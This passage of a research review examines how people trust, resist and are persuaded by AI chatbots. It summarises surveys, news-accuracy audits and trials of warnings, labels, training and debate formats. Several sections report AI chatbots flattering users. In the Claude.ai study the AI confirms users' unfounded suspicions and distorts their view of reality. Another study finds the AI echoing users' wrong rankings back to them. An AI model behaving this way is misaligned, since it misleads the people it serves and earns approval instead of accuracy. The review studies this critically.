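Some people reject an AI's conclusion without disputing many of its claims. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their reanalysis of transcripts from a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which an AI argued against participants' conspiracy theories. They examined how participants evaluated and resisted the chatbot, and found that resistance was central to the responses of those most invested in their theory.

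Several of these participants treated the AI as gullible. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Another thought it believed anything in writing. Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human failings to a machine and dismiss it because of them. Others claimed that liberals program all chatbots, and some refused to keep arguing with a computer.

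Someone can use objections like these to reject any number of claims at once. One participant was not ready to accept official government sources as proof of openness. For someone who thinks that way, ten claims from ten government documents all come from one source, so they don't count as independent evidence. Whether this is reasonable depends on the source. If the person would dismiss a sound argument and an unsound one on the same grounds, they are doing a poor job of telling the two apart.

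The quotations show that such reactions occur but not how common they are, because Wardle and colleagues give no counts in the article. The quotations also come from conversations in which the AI defended the better-supported side, so it isn't known whether the same people would have been as resistant to an AI that agreed with them. Wardle and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt at persuasion may strengthen the original belief, but establishing this would require follow-up interviews or repeated measurements.

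Conviction can also last for several weeks. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic with the same AI model in four weekly sessions. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. After each session, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Their conviction tended to persist, while people who trusted language models more also tended to report a larger change of opinion.

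Carrillo and colleagues point out that someone may find an argument compelling and still keep their original position. Their study doesn't establish how often this happens, because they didn't ask participants whether they believed the AI's individual claims. In the first three rounds, the chat window also suggested challenges to the AI, such as asking whether it was sure, which may have encouraged participants to resist. The word "only" in the paper's title is also too strong, because the evidence consists of associations between personality, trust and reported change.

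### Measuring both beliefs in one study

No published experiment appears to have measured how much users believe both an AI's individual claims and the conclusion those claims support. The closest results come from studies of related questions, such as the one described earlier in which students rated an adviser as often wrong and then followed it.

A suitable study could borrow the 0-to-100 slider that Wu and colleagues used. Participants would rate the conclusion before and after the AI's reply and, after it, several of the claims. For each of these claims, they would also say how likely the conclusion would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Their own answers then imply a level of belief in the conclusion:

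implied belief = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the chance that the claim is true, a is the chance that the conclusion is true if the claim is true, and b is the chance that the conclusion is true if the claim is false. Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the censuses happened. She thinks the total of 200,000 would be 80 per cent likely if they did and 10 per cent likely if they didn't. Her implied belief in the total is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24 per cent. If she reports 60 per cent, the gap is 36 points.

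Because the formula takes one claim at a time, the claims don't have to be independent. But people have to say what they would believe in other circumstances, which many find hard. Some might also adjust those answers to justify what they already think, which would hide the gap. Half the participants should therefore rate the conclusion first, and the other half should rate the claims first.

The experimenters would then tell participants that one of the false claims, chosen at random, was false. Belief in the conclusion should then fall to b, the level they had named. If the teacher learns that there was no census and stays at 40 per cent instead of dropping to 10, the claim still influences her. Giving some participants another explanation along with the correction would test the model-updating account, and asking everyone again two weeks later would test the accounts based on memory.

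Consistent answers can still rest on a one-sided selection of evidence. To test for this, the researchers could tell half the participants, before they rate the conclusion, that the AI was instructed to argue for this side and would have argued for the other if instructed to. They would also need matched sound and unsound arguments to check whether the notice simply lowered belief in both. If the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across people, which is a guess, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take about 390 people in each.

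## Surveys and records of everyday use

Nearly all the results so far come from people who knew they were in an experiment. To learn about trust in ordinary life, researchers can ask people what they think and do, or study the conversations people already have with AI.

### What people say about trusting and checking

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They recruited about 1,000 people per country from online panels, matching the population by age, gender and region. Each person answered the question "How willing are you to trust AI?" about one of four kinds of AI, chosen at random. Across all four kinds, 46 per cent were at least somewhat willing, 35 per cent were unwilling and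 19 per cent were neither. For generative AI, which includes chatbots, 44 per cent were willing.

Gillespie and colleagues count both relying on an AI's output and sharing personal data with it as trust, so some people may have been unwilling to trust AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They found that 65 per cent of people viewed AI systems as accurate, reliable and helpful, but only 52 per cent viewed them as safe and ethical. The share who would believe a chatbot's answer could therefore be higher than 46 per cent.

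Willingness to trust AI ranged from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria. People in both countries can use many of the same chatbots, so differences in reliability probably don't explain most of the gap. But the right level of trust also depends on the alternatives to AI. Someone who lives far from a doctor has more reason to act on a doubtful answer about a rash than someone who can see a doctor tomorrow.

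In the survey, Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees who use AI how often they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. Of these employees, 66 per cent said they had, but that figure includes the 24 per cent of employees who had done so only rarely. Fifty-six per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Skipping a check isn't always overtrust, because some errors matter little, such as a wrong comma in a staff newsletter. The researchers didn't ask what the unchecked output was for or whether it was right.

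Employees who trusted AI more tended to examine its output less critically, even after the researchers allowed for other factors such as knowledge of AI. Checking less is a sensible way to save time if the tools deserve the trust, but the survey did not measure how good the tools were.

In 17 countries, the researchers could compare their results with a survey from late 2022. Willingness to rely on AI had fallen from 52 to 43 per cent, while the share of employees using it at work had risen from 54 to 67 per cent. Gillespie and colleagues think people had learned the limits of AI by using it. But the earlier survey took place just before ChatGPT's release, so many people probably had a different kind of AI in mind. Language models also improved over those two years, so the fall could have moved trust closer to the right level or further from it.

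### Trust and error rates for news

To judge whether people trust AI too much, researchers need to know both how much people trust it and how often it is wrong on the same task. News is one of the few subjects with large studies of both. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions. Journalists from the broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they distinguished opinion from fact.

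The EBU (2025) reported that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy. A summary of the study by ASIS, an association of security professionals, adds that 81 per cent had at least one problem of any kind. The assistants' reliability could be from 19 to 80 per cent, depending on what counts as an error. A reader who only wants to know what happened might care most about accuracy, while one who plans to quote the answer also needs the sources to be right.

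The overall figure of 45 per cent also combines assistants with very different rates. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 per cent, and the overall figure would understate the rate for Gemini's users and overstate it for most others.

The journalists judged products that compete with their employers for readers, and DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* explains that the broadcasters are pressing regulators to enforce laws on information and media. Independent judges would have made the results more convincing. The results are also from 2025, and assistants change quickly. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in an earlier BBC test to 37 per cent in this one.

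On audience trust, the EBU and BBC cite separate research that the BBC published at the same time with the polling company Ipsos. Just over a third of UK adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Since 55 per cent of news answers had no significant problem, this could mean that the public trusts AI too little, or that a third of the public trusts a source with significant problems in nearly half its answers.

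Neither conclusion follows, because the first number is a share of people and the second is a share of answers. The first number, like other trust ratings, doesn't show how often people expect the AI to be right. The people in the survey also hadn't read the answers the journalists judged, and most of them probably don't get news this way. The EBU cites a Reuters Institute finding that only 7 per cent of online news consumers, and 15 per cent of those under 25, use AI assistants for news.

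Even if both averages described the same answers, they could not show whether readers tell sound answers from faulty ones. If readers see 100 answers, 45 of them faulty, and accept 35, the accepted answers could all be sound or all be faulty.

| | Sound answers accepted (of 55) | Faulty answers accepted (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly selective readers | 35 | 0 |
| Readers who can't tell the difference | 19 | 16 |
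| Readers who prefer faulty answers | 0 | 35 |

In all three groups, 45 per cent of the answers are faulty and readers accept 35 per cent of all answers. To find out which group real readers resemble, researchers have to record which answers each reader accepted.

### How models argue when nobody asks them to

Surveys and error rates also don't show what kinds of argument people encounter. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines how often models use persuasive techniques in conversations that don't call for persuasion. Language models played both the assistant and the user in its 6,000 simulated conversations, so the results are evidence about models, not people.

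The conversations began with questions based on 40 popular Reddit posts, ten each from forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult topics. Five models played the assistant. The simulated users replied in 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. The researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible in some conversations and gave no such instruction in others.

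Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the assistants' replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques. When the assistants had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. The figure is so high partly because the list is broad. The most common technique, logical appeal, appeared in 69 per cent of replies, and almost any answer that gives a reason could count as a logical appeal. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a reply can contain a technique without being persuasive.

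Framing, or presenting information in a way that favours one view, was the second most common technique, at 34 per cent. The researchers also labelled 372 of the most popular human comments on the same posts. Only 23 per cent used logical appeal, and people relied more than the models did on negative emotions and the testimony of non-experts. When told to persuade, the models used even more logic and framing, and the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21 per cent to 4 per cent.

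The audit gives a rough idea of how often models use each strategy by default, but the researchers chose equal numbers of posts on each topic, and real users don't raise each topic equally often. For example, encouragement appeared in 53 per cent of replies about mental health and 20 per cent of replies overall. If each topic supplied a quarter of the replies, encouragement appeared in only about 8 per cent of replies on the other topics. If one in twenty real conversations were about mental health, the overall figure would be about 11 per cent.

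The labels are also less certain for rare techniques. Two human annotators agreed well overall, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but their score fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally. Nobody checked whether the replies were true, so the audit can't show whether the models used logic more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

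### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai. Claude.ai is the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

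The ratings covered three risks: that the AI would distort the user's view of reality, that the user would leave moral judgements to the AI, and that the user would let it make personal decisions or write personal messages. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

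Classification errors can easily distort rates this low. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would add 0.05 percentage points to the severe rate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level can separate moderate from severe. They warn against treating their figures as precise.

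How the AI distorted reality matters more for trust calibration than the exact rate. Most often, it agreed with something the user already suspected, such as that colleagues were spying on them, and the user then built on that agreement. The AI seldom made up facts. Measures based on switching leave out cases where the AI agrees with an existing suspicion.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. If users' approval tracked reliability, we would expect these shares to be below average.

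Approval was below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that the AI wrote and then regretting it. This is partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify such cases. Feedback may also matter, as it did in the experiments with advisers. People usually find out soon if they have sent a bad message, but they may never learn that a conspiracy they came to believe in was false. Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

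There are other explanations for the ratings. Only some users rate conversations, and they might give a whole conversation a thumbs up more for its warmth than its accuracy. The model also had to judge what was false from the transcript alone, so it could recognise a wild claim but not check whether a user's colleagues really were spying.

Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because people don't always tell a chatbot what they came to believe or what they did next.

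### Logging trust during a task

Chat transcripts seldom show how much someone trusted a particular answer. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that asks users at each step to accept or reject the answer and rate it, then turns their responses into a trust score between 0 and 1. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks with artificial data, producing 144 logged steps. About 85 per cent of the trust score depended on whether they accepted the answer, so the score mostly measures reliance.

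The system also kept a score for the chatbot's trustworthiness. An observer sometimes secretly made the chatbot's answers worse and recorded how serious each flaw was, which lowered this score. In 16 of 25 such cases, the participant's trust score didn't change at all, even though the screen showed both scores. Participants' trust scores also stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps when the system judged that they were trusting the chatbot too much and showed only a standing reminder to verify the output.

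Participants may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and thought them unimportant. The chatbot's score can't be used to tell which, because it reflects the observer's opinion rather than measured accuracy. Its starting value of 0.925 came from the underlying model's result on a general exam benchmark. That value was higher than any participant's initial trust score, so the system classed all 15 people as undertrusting before they had asked anything.

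The order in which a system logs events can also create false cases of overtrust. In one session, the chatbot's score fell to 0.49 because of a flawed answer that the participant hadn't yet seen. Her trust score was still 0.88, so the system recorded a large excess of trust. After she rated the answer, her trust score fell to 0.65.

### What these records lack and what they add

None of these five studies recorded all three things a full test needs: how much people trusted each answer, whether the answer was right, and what they believed beforehand.

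| Study | Trust or reliance | Whether answers were right | Belief beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Trust in AI generally | No | No |
| EBU and BBC news test | No | Yes, as judged by journalists | No |
| Poungpeth and colleagues | No, the users were simulated | No | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Some ratings and signs of action | Only as judged by a model | Sometimes clear from messages |
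| Ding and colleagues | Yes, at each step | Partly, through planted flaws | No |

Not knowing what users believed beforehand is a particular problem with transcripts. A user who ends a conversation certain that her partner is lying may have been just as certain when she began, and she may be right.

The real conversations have stakes that experiments lack. Some users in the Claude.ai study lost money or damaged relationships after acting on what the AI told them. Some conversations also had more than 100 exchanges, while most experiments last a few minutes. But Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether people who use the same assistant for months learn when to doubt it.

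Records of real use can also help researchers choose what to test. None of the experiments described so far tested advice about relationships, the area where Sharma and colleagues found the highest rate of risk. Such advice would be hard to test in an experiment because the AI is given only one side of the story and often nobody can say what the right answer was.

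## Trials of warnings, training and interface changes

Researchers have tried warnings, labels, training and redesigned chat windows to stop people accepting bad answers from AI. An intervention can lower acceptance of bad answers just by making people accept fewer answers overall, including good ones. People get better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones only if their trust in the unsound ones falls by more than their trust in the sound ones.

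A small difference between the falls in acceptance of sound and unsound arguments proves little, because readers can produce one just by raising their threshold for accepting any argument, as the example of sensitivity and bias showed. Percentages can also mislead. Suppose sound arguments move people 12 points and unsound ones 8. A warning that halves both effects leaves 6 and 4, so the truth advantage shrinks from 4 points to 2. Researchers could accurately report that the warning cut persuasion by half, even though it reduced the effect of sound arguments by 6 points and that of unsound ones by only 4.

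To apply this test, a trial needs both kinds of argument, and several of the best-known trials have only one.

### Warnings about persuasion and bias

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants read that language models can sound confident, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

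The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 1.8 points in the first study and 3.2 in the second, where the result fell just short of statistical significance. Another group in the second study also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue. This reduced the change by 3.5 points, not significantly more than the 3.2 points. Each estimate in that study had a margin of error of more than 3 points, so this information could still have had a moderate extra benefit.

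Orchinik and Rand combined the studies and estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent, with an interval from 37 to 60. When they combined the results in points instead, the reduction was 2.1, only about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The two calculations weight the studies and topics differently, so the evidence that warnings reduce persuasion is stronger than the evidence that they halve it.

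Neither study can show whether people became better at judging arguments, because the political questions had no right answers and the researchers didn't vary whether the arguments were sound. It was reasonable for people to discount the arguments somewhat, though, because the AI would have argued for either side.

In the first study, the researchers also randomly assigned the AI to use either facts or emotional appeals. They found no significant variation in the warning's effect across strategies and topics. But judging from the precision of the overall result, the margin of error on the difference between facts and emotional appeals would be about ±2.2 points, which is larger than the warning's average effect. The researchers could therefore have missed a large difference in how well the warning worked against the two strategies.

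General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a change that could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But people can keep their general opinion of AI and still discount a sound argument in the conversation after a warning.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of a warning when the AI's content is accurate. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. GPT-4.1 was instructed to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning also described the possible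 political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points with the strong message, 28 per cent less, and by 0.93 with the milder one. The share of people who completely gave up their misconception dropped from 34 to 22 per cent, so if the economists are right, the warning left about 12 more people in every 100 with a false belief.

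The trial had no group in which the AI argued for something false, so it can't show whether a false argument would have lost even more of its persuasive effect. The 28 per cent lost by accurate arguments here isn't directly comparable with the 48 per cent lost by arguments about contested politics, because the two teams used different messages, topics and scales. Neither team tested unsound arguments, so the difference doesn't show that warnings weaken unsound arguments more than sound ones.

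People who saw the strong message wrote more and argued more with the AI, and showed little sign of dismissing it or losing attention. More scrutiny therefore accompanied less correction, perhaps because people were looking for reasons to reject a source they thought was on the other side. General trust in AI chatbots also fell, by 0.10 standard deviations. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of about 25 on a 0-to-100 scale, that is 2.5 points, just outside the range consistent with Orchinik and Rand's results, so the two findings on general trust may not differ much.

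### Labels and disclaimers

Some proposed laws would require labels on text written by AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it, even though nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it.

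Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, adds that the study had 1,601 participants and used data from 2024, and that the researchers corrected errors in the messages by hand. The study therefore did not deliberately include unsound arguments, but the researchers found no sign that labels reduce belief in accurate content. The AI label described the model as an expert, so a plainer label might have had a different effect.

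Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI than when the same arguments were labeled as written by a human. In another experiment it reviews, people thought less of a source when they knew it was an AI but were just as willing to use its advice.

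Even if a label works as intended, it cannot by itself help people decide which AI answers to accept, because right and wrong answers carry the same label. Unless it prompts people to check the answers, it can only change how readily they accept all of them.

Disclaimers about a model's limitations have the same weakness, but one did improve reliance in a trial that included both right and wrong answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three interventions on two sets of difficult questions: showing a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting words the model was uncertain about, and withholding the model's direct answer. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance the most and took little extra time, though only on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The other two interventions reduced over-reliance, but they slowed people down and didn't improve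 appropriate reliance overall. Participants' confidence tended to rise more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI.

It is unclear why a constant reminder would help people reject wrong answers specifically. It may have led them to work through the logic themselves, which is possible with an LSAT question but harder with a question about plague deaths. In Ding's small study of logged trust, a standing reminder to verify the output usually left people's trust scores unchanged. A disclaimer also has to counteract the effect of an answer that sounds authoritative. Metzger and others found that disclaimers can reduce overtrust in a model, according to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). That meets only half of the test, because people may also have trusted right answers less.

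### Teaching people how persuasion works

Training could work better than a warning if it gave people something to look for. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to authority or fear, which they had identified in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. The full briefing covered how common each group was and which groups tended to appear together. It also included practice on three claims and a reminder that a claim can use a persuasion strategy and still be true.

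Appeals to authority appeared in about 65 per cent of the fact-checked claims. The reminder matters because many true claims cite an authority too. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder, the model became worse at telling true claims from false ones, because it rated the true ones as less credible. With the reminder, it became better at this.

The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups, four of which received different briefings and one of which received none. Participants rated their belief in 7 true claims and 13 AI-written false claims on a scale from 1 to 7. Average belief in the true claims was almost identical across the groups, at 5.08 or 5.09. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points larger after the full briefing than after none, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Since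 belief in true claims barely differed, nearly all of the apparent gain came from lower belief in false claims.

The result was slightly more favourable on a second measure, the area under the curve, which rose from 0.76 to 0.80, just reaching statistical significance. The clearest gain was on claims about unfamiliar topics, where the difference between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80). The difference hardly changed on familiar topics. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but people reported their familiarity with a topic after the briefing, so the briefing may have affected their answers.

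The trial tested single claims, so it doesn't show whether the briefing would help with a long argument. After the full briefing, people named a taught strategy in only 4.1 per cent of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3 per cent without one.

Other training has done less well on this test. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of games that teach people to spot manipulation, which found that the games made people more sceptical but did not improve their discrimination. In another study they cite, training against emotional language improved people's judgement only when researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

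In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead tried teaching people about the source by having them act as a language model in training. Participants predicted words, imitated good answers and chose the replies that earned a higher reward, while a control group watched a video about the history of AI. Afterwards, each of the 274 participants interacted with an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without giving a reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

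The odds that the AI succeeded were 42 per cent lower after the role-play. If half the control group had complied, about 37 per cent of the trained group would have. The AI succeeded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal. The researchers note that among those who paid, trained people gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $63) and less to the AI that asked for money for no reason ($43 against $61). This may reflect selectivity, but the comparison covers only people who had already agreed to pay, in groups that began with roughly 46 people each. A charity appeal is also not the same as a sound argument, so the trial doesn't show whether the training helped people tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

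Training can also change the answers people get from an AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), lessons in AI literacy and prompting improved the AI's advice because it repeated users' own wrong rankings back to them less often. Users' mistakes still carried over into its replies and made both its feedback and the users' final answers worse.

Short lessons may have little effect on reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which, according to its title, a brief AI literacy course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

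### Slowing people down and adapting to their trust

Warnings and lessons are usually the same for everyone, although some people trust an AI too much and others too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the help people got with how much they trusted the AI at that moment. For each of 30 questions, participants answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's advice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. In most of the experiments, the AI was simulated and was right 64 or 71 per cent of the time.

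If trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation that supported its advice. If trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave a reason its advice might be wrong. The last experiment used both types of explanation with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. The table shows the results when trust was low or high.

| | Ordinary advice | Adapted advice |
|---|---|---|
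| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both error rates, at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final answers right, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points, so by this measure people did become more selective. The gap is 100 minus the sum of the error rates.

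The researchers also tested delays with the science questions. When trust was high, they made people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before deciding, which reduced over-reliance and improved final accuracy. When trust was low, they showed the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared, but this did not reduce under-reliance. A pause gives people time to reconsider a hasty decision to accept, but the message gave doubtful users no new reason to believe the advice. Supporting explanations gave them a reason and did reduce under-reliance.

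These results are promising, but the groups were small, each with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. The main comparisons also use only moments when trust was low or high. Since the intervention can change a person's later trust, the people whose trust became low or high may have differed between groups.

The method would be hard to use outside the laboratory. Participants reported their trust in the system after every question, and the best attempt to infer trust from their behaviour correlated at only about 0.5 with those reports. They also always got feedback, unlike most people who use AI. High trust is also sometimes justified. If an AI were right 95 per cent of the time, giving people reasons to doubt it whenever their trust was high would probably do more harm than good.

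### Marking doubtful words and steps

An interface could instead show people which parts of an answer to doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Half the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, and another saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

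| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays improved accuracy or significantly changed the gap. With about 190 judgements of each kind per group, the trial could have missed a change in the gap of up to about 12 points. Highlighting words raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about 6 points, whereas its designers would want people to be less inclined to accept answers.

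One possible reason is that readers assume that unhighlighted words have been verified. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty in parts of a text, warns about this. It also warns that its uncertainty scores are lowest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim, so the most persistent errors would not be highlighted. These warnings are not trial results, but they fit what Villavicencio and colleagues found.

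The diagram of arguments also had the unwanted effect of making people check less. Those who saw it clicked on a source in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for those given no uncertainty information, and searched the web in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 34. They were less confident in their answers but accepted just as many wrong ones. Their searches were better targeted, since they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Perhaps the diagram helped them find doubtful answers but also made them feel they had seen enough.

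The quality of the scores may have limited how well all three displays worked, because the researchers deliberately kept overconfident scores to match what current models produce.

Changing how uncertainty is worded has shown some promise. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while a more impersonal phrase worked less well. We would also need to know the effect on right answers to judge whether users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Steyvers's study of explanations, results were better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

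Links to sources may be more useful than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. Sources therefore helped reliance track correctness, although the paper summarizes this research only briefly. The result is plausible because people can open a source and find that it doesn't support the claim, but the benefit would depend on them opening the links.

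### Why marking false claims may not be enough

Readers might still accept a false conclusion even if an interface marked every false claim. In the earlier example, ten weak claims raised the reader's belief in a conspiracy theory from 20 to 78 per cent. If the interface marked two of the claims as false and she ignored those two, the other eight would still raise her belief to about 67 per cent.

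Marking two false claims could even make her more confident in the theory than marking none. She originally thought each claim had a 30 per cent chance of resting on a real fact. If she assumes that the interface has checked the unmarked claims, she might raise that chance to 60 per cent. Each of the remaining eight claims would then multiply the odds by 1.6 instead of 1.3, taking her belief to about 91 per cent. This would be reasonable if the check were thorough, but not if the tool had only marked the claims it happened to recognise as false.

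Marks also don't show what depends on a claim. In the altered plague reply, the claims about physicians and censuses would carry the same mark, although only the census claim supported the figure of 200,000. A teacher who didn't see this might cross out both claims and keep the figure.

An AI can also mislead people with a selection of true claims, which leaves no false claim to mark. Readers then need to know what the AI left out. This may be partly why the later corrections of conspiracy theories, which gave detailed counter-evidence, worked so well.

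### Presenting the opposing case

One direct way to reveal what an argument leaves out is to have a second AI argue against it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 Americans, of whom half accepted the mainstream science on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Before and after a conversation with AI, they judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some conversations, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. Participants could question the AIs, which all had sources to cite.

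Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two advisers and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, though they remained overconfident. The advantage was clear among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it could have been due to chance.

The researchers report results separately for when the single adviser was right and when it was wrong, so the test can be applied.

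| Conversation | Ended with the right answer | Ended with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, who was right | 84% | 16% |
| One adviser, who was wrong | 37% | 63% |
| Two opposing advisers | 70% | 30% |

Adding an opponent reduced acceptance of the false position from 63 to 30 per cent, but also reduced acceptance of the true one from 84 to 70 per cent. These percentages come from 896 conversations with only 68 people, so they are less precise than if each conversation had been with a different person.

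Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. By these figures, a single adviser would do as well as a debate if it were right about 70 per cent of the time, and better if it were right more often. The real threshold could differ, since people might respond differently to an adviser they knew to be reliable. If an assistant is usually right, it may make more sense to offer the opposing case only on important or doubtful questions.

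Debate mainly helped people keep answers that were already right. People with mainstream views corrected about 43 per cent of their initial errors after a debate and 42 per cent after talking to a single adviser. But they abandoned 13 per cent of their initially right answers after a debate, compared with 36 per cent after a single adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of written debates about little-known science and technology. Each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent in the debate group, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference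 in their final accuracy could be due to chance.

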